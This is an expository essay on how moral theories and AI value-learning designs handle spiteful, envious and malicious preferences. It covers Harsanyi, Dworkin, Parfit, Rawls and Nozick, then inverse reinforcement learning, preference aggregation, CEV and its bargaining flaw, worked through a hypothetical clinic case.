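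Harsanyi replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the right state of mind. A man who wants his neighbour to lose her job because he wrongly thinks she reported him to the police would drop the wish once he learned the truth. But another man might know all the facts, think clearly and still want her to lose it. Harsanyi therefore also excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they are true preferences.

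Excluding spiteful preferences can reverse a moral verdict. Suppose that 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching an innocent man suffer a loss of 500 units. The cruelty produces a net gain of 500 if everything counts, but a net loss of 500 if the spectators' malicious pleasure is excluded.

Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought people's moral duties to one another rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, he wrote, but "not with his whole personality". The spectators' wishes for food, rest and friendship count as much as anyone's, and only their hostile wishes are excluded.

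Harsanyi acknowledged the contrary view of the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are being tortured and enjoys the thought. He preferred this to a universe in which the same belief makes the inhabitant miserable. Smart held that malice is bad because it usually leads to harm, but that the pleasure itself is not bad.

Critics can object that a preference utilitarian who filters preferences on moral grounds has brought in another moral standard. Harsanyi's own arguments for utilitarianism support this objection. Someone with an equal chance of being anybody might turn out to be a spectator, with a spectator's tastes, and so has a reason to count the spectators' enjoyment.

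Harsanyi also derived utilitarianism from a set of axioms. One of them holds that if somebody prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. Suppose a woman no longer cares about her old trophy, but an envious rival wants it melted down. The axiom implies that melting it is morally better, but Harsanyi's filter gives the rival's wish no weight. So neither of his arguments for utilitarianism justifies the filter.

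He could reply that goodwill is the reason to care about other people's preferences at all, so it isn't an extra standard. This reply works well for the 1,000 spectators, because goodwill towards the victim is a reason to reject their wish. It works less well for the trophy, because melting it would hurt nobody and goodwill towards the rival might even be a reason to do it.

Harsanyi admitted that the theory was incomplete. He compared his exclusion to the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests. Nelson had given no clear criterion for telling them apart, and Harsanyi thought that a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major advance. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that Harsanyi's other exclusion, of rash or overexcited choices, makes the theory inconsistent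 and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

### Personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed filtering preferences by whom they concern rather than by how nasty they are. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that his book *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) separates personal preferences, about what the person holding them does or gets, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that only personal preferences should count when a government distributes goods and opportunities, because including external ones amounts to double counting.

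Suppose a city has one garden plot to give away, and Sarah and Tom each want it with a strength of 10. Two of Sarah's friends also want her to have it, each with a strength of 4. Her claim totals 18 against Tom's 10. Tom wants the plot as much as Sarah does, but he loses because fewer people love him. Now suppose that Sarah has no friends, but two people dislike Tom and want him not to get it, each with a strength of 4. His claim falls to 2 against Sarah's 10, so spite towards Tom puts him behind by 8, just as affection for Sarah did.

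In a later essay on pornography, Dworkin imagined a constitution that counts one woman's preferences twice, which he thought nobody would accept as fair. But a neutral constitution would have a similar effect if many people loved her and wanted her preferences to count twice, and officials gave weight to that wish. He then considered a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of what they want and Jews less, just because of who they are. An official who tried to satisfy this preference would be helping to carry out a theory that denies the utilitarian belief that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight.

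A utilitarian can reply that officials would count only the Nazi's disappointment, without endorsing the Nazi's theory. Dworkin thought this reply inadequate, because utilitarians cannot claim that their principle is true and also treat its denial as just another preference to satisfy.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nothing is counted twice. He argued that Sarah's wish and each friend's wish count once, and that leaving out the friends' wishes means ignoring the friends. Dworkin avoids this objection in the later essay by saying that the issue is whether officials can count a preference without contradicting their own case for utilitarianism, not whether they literally count it twice.

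His rule would also exclude kind preferences. A father's wish for his sick daughter to recover is external, and so is a stranger's wish for the government to feed the hungry. Officials would still count the daughter's wish to recover, and the father could still spend his money on her treatment. But a voter who supports a policy because it will satisfy the most people also has an external preference, so the rule would exclude the preferences of sincere utilitarians.

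The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts this symmetry. He argues that social evaluation should rest on people's welfare and ignore any further concern for others, whether altruistic or malicious. A spiteful person's enjoyment of someone else's loss would presumably still count as part of the spiteful person's welfare, but the mere wish for that loss would not.

Harsanyi's filter keeps kind preferences, and he expected most people to care more about family and friends than about strangers. A drawback is that popular people's interests get more weight in his sum, as Sarah's did when her friends' wishes counted. Dworkin also thought that a utilitarian who discounts preferences because they are "ignoble" can no longer claim to treat people as equals. He rejected the Nazi's preference because it contradicts the principle of equal weight. That reason applies less clearly to ordinary spite, since someone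 may want a rival to fail without believing that the rival's preferences matter less.

### Laundering preferences

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin 2010), a chapter first published in 1986, also starts from the problem of perverse preferences. A person may gain utility from eating when starving or from indulging a taste for cruelty, and a theory that considers only the amount of utility cannot distinguish these gains. Preference laundering removes some preferences before the total is calculated, while a legal right forbids certain results however large the total in their favour.

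Goodin defends laundering preferences mostly by appealing to people's own standards. Many people have preferences about their preferences. A woman may envy her sister and wish she did not, so ignoring her envy follows her own judgement. People also censor themselves in public because they have to give reasons that others could accept, and disliking someone is not a good reason to tax him. If people already leave some of their wishes out of public debate, a government that ignores those wishes is hardly imposing a foreign standard.

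These grounds don't cover people who are content to be spiteful, because they have no higher preference that conflicts with the spite. People can also learn to describe ill will as a principle, and then public debate changes what they say more than what they want. One could argue instead that people's preferences matter because people deserve respect, so a wish to degrade others has no claim to be satisfied. But this argument relies on respect as a separate moral standard, as Harsanyi's relied on goodwill.

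### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, reducing it may be good whether or not anyone wants it reduced. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls people who believe inequality is bad in itself "telic egalitarians". They usually also believe that it is good for people to be better off, and they weigh the two values against each other.

The levelling-down objection is that telic egalitarians must see something good in a change that harms some people and benefits nobody. Suppose half of a population is at 100 and the other half at 200, on a scale of well-being where each unit is an equal benefit. A disaster then leaves everyone at 100. Nobody is better off and half are much worse off, but the inequality has gone, so a telic egalitarian must think the world has improved in one respect. Parfit also gives the example of blinding everyone who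 can see, without helping anyone who is already blind.

Most egalitarians do not think that such a change is better overall. Parfit calls them Moderates if they believe that a gain to some people which harms nobody always outweighs the inequality it creates. Strong Egalitarians believe that the inequality can outweigh the gain. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows the difference. Let the value of an outcome be

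average well-being − c × (gap between the two halves)

where c is the weight on inequality. If the better-off half gains g and nobody loses, the average rises by g/2 and the penalty for inequality rises by cg. The gain therefore outweighs the inequality whenever c is below 0.5. The table uses a c of 0.4.

| Outcome | Average | Penalty for inequality | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
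| Half at 100, half at 200 | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Half at 70, half at 200 | 135 | 52 | 83 |
| Everyone at 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

A Moderate with this c gives equality enough weight to prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, although the better off would gain more than three times what the worse off lost. Yet they would not level down from 100 and 200 to 100 for everyone, because the value would fall from 110 to 100. This does not fully answer the objection, since critics deny that removing the penalty of 40 is good in any way.

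### Replies to the objection

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin attributes the force of the levelling down objection to a principle he calls the Slogan. According to this principle, one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody, and it cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Temkin argues that the principle is false.

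His main example compares two possible afterlives for saints and sinners. The saints have a well-being of 80 in both, while the sinners have 20 in the first and 100 in the second. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, but many people would think it worse in one respect, because the sinners do better than the saints. If they are right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and inequality might be one reason it is worse.

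The philosopher John Broome replied that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, who suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints might never learn how the sinners are doing, or might be happy for them. He also imagines a world containing only sinners, who fare splendidly, and thinks this is unjust too, although the sinners are hardly victims. Broome saw no injustice there, because he thought desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another.

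"Equality is not all that matters," Temkin writes. "But it matters some." He accepts the implication that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than one where everyone is, although he would not blind anyone to remove the inequality.

Parfit (2012) responds in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the objection does not depend on the Slogan. Someone may think it good to punish wrongdoers even when this benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in misfortunes that leave everyone equally badly off. The saints and sinners example therefore undermines one argument against telic egalitarianism without showing that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit concludes that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

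Other egalitarians, whom Parfit calls deontic, avoid the problem because they object to injustice in how people treat one another and do not think inequality is bad in itself. They can say there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the worse off.

Parfit defends another alternative, the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how anyone else is doing. He compares this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, but not because other people are lower down. On this view, there is no reason to level down.

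### When paying to prevent inequality is a moral choice

If equality has value in itself, a person who pays to prevent inequality may be acting on a true moral belief. People who press the levelling-down objection tend to doubt this. As Temkin describes their view, only a misanthrope or someone moved by "the basest form of envy" could see any reason to level down. But someone who isn't the poorer party can also believe that equality matters, and may object to a gap between two strangers.

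Even so, equality would have to matter a great deal to justify destroying someone's money. In the bonus experiment, spending a penny destroyed five of someone else's, which lowered the average by 3 pence and the gap by 4. If each penny counts as one unit of well-being, burning is worthwhile only if c is above 0.75. A Moderate, whose c is below 0.5, would have a reason to burn the money but a stronger reason not to.

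Inequality can also be bad because of its effects. Parfit mentions conflict, envy and the power some people gain over others. Suppose a villager pays to stop a rich neighbour from buying every well. The neighbour misses out on a gain, but the levelling-down objection does not apply, because the other villagers benefit by not having to depend on the neighbour for water.

Someone who objects only to other people's advantages, and prefers to destroy those advantages even when they could be shared, gives little evidence of an egalitarian motive.

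### Envy, resentment and self-esteem

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published 1971) distinguishes envy from resentment. Envy is hostility towards others being better off than us, even when their advantage takes nothing from us. Resentment is a moral feeling, so people who resent having less must be prepared to show that institutions are unjust or that others have wronged them. Rawls uses "spite" more narrowly than most writers, for when a better-off person denies others benefits that he does not need and cannot use.

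This distinction is a problem for Harsanyi, who listed resentment with envy and malice. If resentment can rest on a real injustice, a government that discards it may also discard a valid complaint. Harsanyi could answer that his sum already includes whatever the victims have lost.

Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without envy, and only then asks whether a society based on those principles would arouse enough envy to undermine itself. He thinks some envy is excusable, because gaps in wealth and opportunity can be so large that they wound people's self-respect and nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. People may then justifiably resent being made envious.

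Three conditions make hostile outbreaks more likely:

- People lack confidence in their own worth and in their ability to do anything worthwhile.
- Their society often makes them feel this painfully, by displaying how much better off others are.
- They see no constructive alternative to imposing a loss on the better off.

Rawls expected a just society to weaken all three. Equal rights would support people's self-respect, people would mostly compare themselves with others in similar positions, and the rich would avoid humiliating displays. Excusable envy is therefore a reason to reconsider a society's institutions, not a licence to harm a particular rich person. Rawls also answered conservative writers who dismissed demands for equality as envy. He argued that they would first have to show that the equality demanded was unjust and bound to make everyone worse off in the end, including the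 least advantaged.

Robert Nozick was less hopeful about removing envy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he described an envious person as someone who, if they cannot have what another person has, prefers that the other person not have it either. He traced envy to self-esteem, which depends on comparison. In his example, a man in an isolated village makes 15 basketball shots out of 150 and thinks he is very good because everyone else makes only one. When a professional star arrives, the man plays no worse than before but can no longer think so well of himself.

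Nozick inferred that equalising wealth would not end envy, because people would compare themselves in some other way. A fair gap may even hurt more than an unfair one, because workers can tell themselves that an owner merely inherited a factory, but they can't say this of a former workmate who built one. Celse's experiment offers some support, since participants who destroyed money destroyed more of it when the gap depended on effort. If Nozick is right, making people's gains fair would not have the calming effect that Rawls expected. Nozick's remedy was for people to value many different things, so that no single ranking determines who feels successful.

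### One act with two motives

Suppose Anna and Ben do the same work equally well, but their manager shows favouritism by giving Ben a bonus worth 100. Anna can pay 10 to have it cancelled, and nobody else will get the money. Cancelling it would be worth 60 to her because she thinks the bonus is unfair, and another 70 because she dislikes Ben and would enjoy his disappointment.

If every preference counts, cancelling the bonus produces a net gain of 20. If Anna's ill will doesn't count, cancelling it produces a net loss of 50. If her wish for fairness doesn't count as a preference either, the loss is 110. The views treat her two motives as follows.

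| View | Anna's ill will | Anna's fairness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered preference utilitarianism | Counts in full | Counts in full, as one more preference |
| Harsanyi | Does not count | Does not count if it is resentment; an impartial moral judgement is also not part of the sum |
| Dworkin | Does not count, because it is external | Her wish about Ben's pay does not count, but the bonus may still be unjust |
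| Goodin | Does not count if she disowns it or could not defend it in public | Can count |
| Temkin | Adds nothing | A smaller undeserved gap is good in one respect, whatever her motive |
| Priority View | Adds nothing | Adds nothing, because cancelling the bonus helps nobody |
| Rawls | Is no claim of justice, though envy may be excusable | Counts if she can show an injustice |
| Nozick | Gives her no claim | Counts only if the manager had no right to give the bonus |

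Anna's malice does not weaken the fairness claim if that claim rests on facts about the bonus. Cancelling the bonus could be right even if she asked for that partly for a bad reason.

But the filters work only if her motives can be separated, which may be impossible. One test is whether she would still pay if Ben were her friend. With the values above, she would, because fairness alone is worth more to her than the 10 she pays. But if fairness and ill will were worth 6 each, she would pay only because she had both motives. Her dislike of Ben might also make the bonus seem less fair, or the favouritism might be why she dislikes him.

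Dworkin met the same problem when he considered why people object to public displays of pornography. He concluded that more information would not solve it, because our words for motives do not draw the distinctions we need. A society could ignore all such mixed attitudes as tainted, but he preferred a rule that nobody should suffer serious damage if only such attitudes could justify it. Under a similar rule for pay, Anna's objection alone would not justify taking a large bonus from Ben, but proof that the manager had broken the company's pay rules could.

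## What a value-learning system could do with spiteful preferences

An AI system that learned what people want by observing them would also learn from their spiteful choices. It could not identify these from behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits many different preferences. Its designers could have it count spiteful preferences, filter them out, work from what people would want after reflection, or follow agreed rules instead. Counting every preference is risky because even very weak ill will can outweigh all of one person's interests if enough people share it. The alternatives require somebody to decide which wishes are legitimate. Because spite is rare, a filter could easily exclude more people with fair complaints than people with spiteful ones.

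### What behaviour cannot reveal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a common method of value learning, the system observes what someone does and looks for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain it. Suppose it records that a woman paid 20 pence to destroy a stranger's £1.00 bonus. If it assumes that she chose sensibly, it can infer that the destruction was worth at least 20 pence to her, but not whether she acted out of envy, spite, a belief that the stranger deserved it or, if the stranger could have struck back, fear.

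More observations can separate these motives, but a harder problem would remain even if the system could predict everything she will ever do. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The system observes only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence whenever

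p(R) = π

Some planner satisfies this equation for every possible R, since a planner could produce π whatever the person wanted. The woman's choice therefore fits a competent attempt to hurt the stranger as well as it fits an attempt to help that is so inept it does the opposite. The system also cannot find a cautious course that is safe under every reading. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half the worst possible loss.

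Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Three absurd accounts of the woman are about as simple as any account can be:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
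- She wants to do exactly what she does, so everything she does is a perfect success.
- She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs only a record of her behaviour and a few more lines of code. A believable account must also specify how strongly each of her biases affects her, which probably makes it longer. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this last point as an informal conjecture, and all their results on simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. They also show that reversing both halves of a believable account, so that the woman wants the opposite and plans backwards, produces an account about as simple as the original. We therefore cannot tell a spiteful person from a kind one by preferring simpler accounts.

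This kind of ambiguity matters for a value-learning system because the system has to act on what it infers. Helping the woman get what she wants would ruin the stranger on one account and enrich the stranger on the other. In physics, the ambiguity would do no harm because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction.

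### Extra choices and questions

People constantly guess one another's motives and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone, so designers would have to build some of them into a value-learning system. One candidate is that people usually choose what they want when a choice is simple and they understand it.

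Given that assumption, the system could learn a lot about the woman from a few extra choices. It could test whether she would still pay if the stranger were poorer than her, had worked hard for the bonus or could not retaliate, which would help to separate spite from envy, fear and concerns about who deserves the bonus. It could also ask her to choose, at the same price, between raising the poorer of two strangers and lowering the richer one. If she only disliked the gap between them, she would have no reason to prefer lowering the richer one.

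The system could also ask her why she paid. But her answer is also behaviour that the system has to interpret, so it would need a further assumption about when people tell the truth. People who knew that the system ignored spite would have a reason to say they were motivated by fairness.

Many current systems assume that people choose rationally apart from random errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises the usual version, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value to the person. Suppose someone burns a stranger's money in 60 rounds out of 100. With the model's rationality parameter set to 1, the system infers that burning is worth ln(60/40), or about 0.41 units, more to that person than not burning. Random errors average out over many rounds, but a steady bias does not, so if the person burned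 money because the experiment seemed to call for it, a thousand more rounds would only make the system more confident in its mistake. Macé and colleagues list preferences inferred from people, correctly or not, among the possible sources of spite in AI.

The choice of assumptions is also open to dispute. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. Two teams of designers could therefore watch the same people and find different amounts of spite.

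### What happens when a system adds preferences up

A system that could identify every preference correctly and measure them all on a common scale might add them up and choose the outcome with the highest total. Whether spite distorts the total depends on how many people direct it at the same target.

Take two people with welfare x₁ and x₂, each of whom loses s for every unit the other has. Their utilities are x₁ − s·x₂ and x₂ − s·x₁, which add up to

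(1 − s)(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose two people each have a utility equal to their own welfare minus s times the other's welfare. If a system adds their utilities, their spite does not change which outcome ranks highest as long as s is below 1, because the sum is always (1 − s) times their total welfare. For example, with s at 0.5 and welfare of 10 and 6, the utilities are 7 and 1, and their sum is 8, half of the total welfare of 16.

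The result changes when many people dislike one target. If n people each lose s for every unit of the target's welfare, each such unit adds

1 − n·s

to the sum. This is negative once n is greater than 1/s. With s at 0.01, more than 100 people are enough, and the system should then harm the target even though none of the 100 gains anything except satisfaction. These people need not be full of hatred. Someone with an s of 0.01 would pay no more than a penny to cost the target a pound. With 1,000 such people, the sum would rise by 9 units for every unit the target lost.

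General spite is no safer in a large group. If each of n people puts a weight of −s on every other person's welfare, a system that adds up their preferences gives total welfare a weight of 1 − (n − 1)s. If s is 0.01, this weight is negative in any group of more than 101 people, and the system would rank a society with less total welfare above one with more.

Envy does not grow in this way in the many-person version of the Fehr-Schmidt model, which averages each person's gaps over everyone else. Suppose one person is ahead of n equally poor people and gains another unit. Each of the n people loses α/n, so together they lose α, whether there are ten of them or ten million. The rich person, who dislikes being ahead, loses β. With the average estimates of α and β, the sum changes by

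1 − 0.467 − 0.331 = 0.202

The system would therefore allow the gain, however many people envied it. But this result depends on the averaging, which is an assumption about people that games with two or four players cannot test for a population of millions. If people envied one particular billionaire as strongly in a country of millions as in a group of two, three people with an α of 0.467 would be enough to outweigh the billionaire's gain.

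### A treatment for ten people

A hypothetical case shows how the options differ. An AI system manages healthcare for a town of 1,000 people. A new treatment would give each patient 20 more healthy years. For the first few years, the clinic can treat only ten people, and it plans to sell those places to the highest bidders. After that, everyone could have the treatment. Six hundred residents ask the system to block it for the following reasons.

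| Residents | Reason for objecting | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | They want the ten patients to lose | Nothing that leaves the patients better off |
| 240 | They think it unfair to sell the places | A lottery, or selection by medical need |
| 200 | They expect never to get the treatment | A binding timetable for wider access |
| 100 | They think the treatment is dangerous | Good results from a trial |

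The system receives 600 identical requests and does not know these numbers.

### Counting every preference

The best argument for counting every preference, including spiteful ones, is that nobody gets the power to dismiss other people's wishes. The system must still measure how strongly people want things, but not judge why they want them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposal for safe AI starts from a similar idea. As *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* summarises it, a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

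Counting everyone's preferences also gives potential victims some protection. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. If an operator wanted to ruin a neighbour out of spite, a directly aligned system would help, while a socially aligned one would count the neighbour's loss.

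In the treatment case, this protection is weak. The ten patients would gain 200 healthy years in total. If each of the 600 objectors values blocking the treatment more than four months of their own healthy life, their combined preferences outweigh that gain and the system blocks the treatment.

However, permanently blocking the treatment would also deprive the other 990 residents of 20 years of healthy life each. To justify blocking it, each objector would then have to value doing so at more than 33 years of healthy life, which is more than the treatment would give them. Most of the 600 objectors presumably do not want it blocked that badly. A system that counted their requests without correcting their mistakes could therefore do them great harm, even if none of them were spiteful.

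### Filtering out ill will

A value-learning system could also remove spiteful preferences before adding up the rest, as Harsanyi and Goodin suggested for moral theory and government. In *Human Compatible*, Russell cautiously favours having machines give no weight to a wish for others to suffer. But he points out that envy and pride have the same mathematical form as ill will, because they also give negative weight to another person's success.

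Suppose Alice is fond of Bob and gives his welfare a weight of 0.3. She also envies him when he is ahead and enjoys being ahead herself, and each of these adds −0.2. Her total weight on Bob's welfare is −0.1. A system that inferred only this total would classify her as mildly spiteful, although she would be glad of any good fortune of his that did not invite comparison.

The case for a filter is strongest when many people have a weak wish to harm one person, because the filter removes the risk that they will prevail by numbers alone. It helps the ten patients much less. Removing the 60 spiteful requests leaves 540, still a majority of the town, and raises the strength of feeling needed to block the treatment only from 4 months to about 4.4.

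A filter also must not remove legitimate anger. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, in which someone pays to punish a person who has broken a social norm. A system that records only who lost money can confuse such punishment with spite. A filter that removed every wish to impose a loss would also remove a victim's wish to see a thief fined.

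Designers could filter the training data instead of individual requests. Macé and colleagues suggest removing human feedback that might select for spite, and not rewarding AI systems for doing better than others in shared tasks. They expect this to require few resources. Researchers could then test the finished model for spite. A system without any spite might be easier for others to exploit, though Macé and colleagues do not currently think this makes the change harmful overall.

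### Extrapolating what people want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It should then act where those improved wishes largely agree. Replacing present wishes with improved ones is called extrapolation, and the proposal is usually called CEV.

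In Yudkowsky's example of a hostile wish, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Helping Fred therefore does not include killing Steve. This reasoning relies on Fred's own values, whereas a filter needs an outside judgement that hatred is bad.

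Extrapolation could also help people who don't fully understand their own motives. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, someone campaigns against green shoes and believes they are acting from goodwill. After seeing a full record of their emotions, they discover that much of their motivation was bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they change their mind.

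Yudkowsky considered extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He objected that the judgement that compassion is better than hatred itself comes from human minds, so the process should draw it from everyone, not just the programmers. He accepted that if only 20 percent of people cared about kindness, the other 80 percent might allow the torture of newly created minds, or strip the 20 percent of any influence. He refused to rule this out in advance because he thought programmers who determined the result would be taking over the world. His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the system off but could not alter the outcome.

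In the treatment case, better information would settle many of the objections. If the treatment is safe and will reach everyone, the 100 residents who fear it and the 200 who expect to miss out will have no reason to block it once they know this. The 240 who object to the sale might still object, perhaps rightly. The 60 might disown their wish, as Fred would.

The ten patients would also be better protected than under a majority vote, because a few people's strong wish can outweigh many people's weak one. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. That rule does not settle the case, because the objectors want to prevent a treatment and the patients want to prevent interference with it. He soon came to doubt that such rules belonged in the system's starting design.

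### Whether cruelty survives reflection

Extrapolation protects people from spite only if spite tends to fade. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that it mostly would. According to the essay, rulers do many cruel things to keep power, and a completely secure ruler would have no need to crush rivals or rig elections. It also argues that people exaggerate their enemies' wickedness, and that even dictators have friends and people they love, and share much of the ordinary human sense of beauty. The essay does not claim that all minds would come to agree, and it accepts that some people might want cruelty however long they reflected. But it puts the chance that Putin's extrapolated wishes would turn out well at over 90 percent.

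The essay also argues that the damage hatred could do is limited. A ruler who hated one man could torture him forever, but few people would want to create trillions of copies of him to torture. The author therefore prefers a future ruled by a bad person to an empty one.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that some people enjoy terrorising others and would want victims in their ideal world. Another pointed to people who find it funny to send flashing images to epilepsy sufferers. A religious believer who wants sinners in hell may have come to see their suffering as part of a just world, and could keep that view after losing belief in God. A selfish ruler might also leave most of the universe unused and live in a small court of frightened subjects, with no large, happy civilisation to outweigh the cruelty.

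There is other evidence that some cruelty is an end in itself. Some people tell researchers that they have hurt others for their own enjoyment. In economic games, people take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, so self-protection cannot be their only motive. The desire for revenge may have evolved because it deterred attacks, but people can feel it even when it deters nobody. More knowledge would correct a false belief that a victim had done wrong, but it would not necessarily remove a basic desire for the victim to suffer.

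The disagreement continued in the comments on a reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026). One commenter guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that the figure might be 10 percent among those who reach great power. They had also looked at hereditary rulers who lived fairly secure lives, and thought that about half had ruled well while the rest had served the interests of the nobles around them. Others discussed whether the same person could end up kind or cruel depending on the order of their experiences. Most people dislike beer at first and learn to enjoy it, and a taste for cruelty might develop in the same way. A critic replied that tastes depend on beliefs, and that a man who enjoys feeling superior might stop enjoying it if he honestly asked himself whether he was superior.

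All of these numbers are guesses, and nobody can run the experiment. Envy seems more likely than sadism to fade, because a person who feels secure and respected has less reason to envy anyone. It also matters whose wishes the system extrapolates. If 1 percent of people stayed cruel, they would have little influence on a system that added up everyone's wishes, but one of them might be the person in charge. For this reason, Althaus warns in *David Althaus's Shortform* that solving technical alignment will not necessarily lead to a good future, and is most worried about malevolent personalities and fanatical ideologies.

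### When bargaining rewards cruelty

The method used to combine people's wishes can also give power to a small cruel minority. In one version of CEV, delegates representing every person negotiate over what the system should do. They bargain as if one randomly chosen vote would decide the outcome, although no vote is actually drawn. Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this rule rewards people who want to hurt others.

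Arbital now includes a note by Yudkowsky that accepts the criticism and gives figures. Suppose that 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that for its victims this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, the imaginary lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everyone else. They would do better to accept an empty future than to risk the lottery, so the 1 percent can demand almost everything in return for not voting for hell. The delegates of the 1 percent do not have to bluff, because they really do prefer the hell. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

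Cederborg's remedy gives people control over which preferences about them count. A preference about Steve would count only if it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approved of counting it. Nobody could then gain anything by wanting Steve to suffer. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* extends the objection to every design in which an AI system does what a group wants, since a single member has almost no influence over what the group wants done to that member.

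This rule would protect the ten patients from the 60 spiteful residents. It would still count the safety objection, which expresses concern for the patients, though the patients might dispute it. But it would exclude the fairness objection "those ten should not be treated", which is about the patients, and count "I should have an equal chance of treatment", which is about the speaker. Whether a fair complaint counts may therefore depend on how someone words it, which is much the same weakness as in Dworkin's exclusion of preferences about other people.

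### Replacing preferences with agreed norms

Designers could also stop treating preferences as the final standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that learning from people's choices is not enough to make an AI system ethical, because people may choose wrongly. Designers would still have to decide whose behaviour the system learns from and whether to exclude plainly unethical people. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection.

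Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A medical system and a personal assistant would then follow different norms, and neither would try to maximise the satisfaction of humanity's combined preferences. They also criticise current methods for confusing judgements about what people want overall with judgements about how well something meets a particular norm.

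If the system asks the town's residents whether they want these ten people treated, a resident who hates one of them can answer no out of spite. If it instead asks how the clinic should choose its first patients, that resident has to name a rule that would also apply to them and their family. In the example, a lottery, a timetable and a safety trial might satisfy 540 of the 600 objectors, and the ten winners would still get their 20 years.

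Spite also causes problems for negotiation. If everyone must agree, each of the 60 spiteful residents has a veto. If a majority is enough, the 600 can ban the treatment and call the ban a norm. The residents could instead agree that only reasonable objections count, but then somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, which amounts to filtering preferences again.

Rights could set limits that no majority can override, but Gabriel notes that rights are hard to add up, and that it may be difficult to guarantee that a system that learns by maximising a total score will respect them. Korinek and Balwit accept that perfect social alignment is unattainable, and expect designers to work with a partial ranking of outcomes, backed by laws and social norms. A partial ranking may be enough for the clinic. The residents could disagree about the best way to choose patients and still agree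 that a lottery followed by treatment for everyone is better than no treatment.

### Who decides, and what mistakes cost

Each of these options gives somebody influence over which preferences matter. Programmers choose the assumptions behind a filter and the starting point of an extrapolation. Yudkowsky thought programmers deserved no more say than anyone else, and wrote that if he set down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. A majority has a better claim to speak for the public, but in the treatment case it would be judging its own motives. Cederborg's rule gives the decision to the person a preference concerns, and people will seldom approve even a fair complaint against themselves.

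Even an impartial judge would make many mistakes, because most objectors are not spiteful. Suppose that a filter flags 90 percent of spiteful objectors and 10 percent of the others. Among the 600 objectors, it would flag 54 of the 60 who are spiteful and 54 of the 540 who are not, so half of the people it filters out would not be spiteful. If only 1.7 percent of the objectors were spiteful, as were the students in the Czech and Slovak burning experiment, 13 percent of those flagged would be spiteful.

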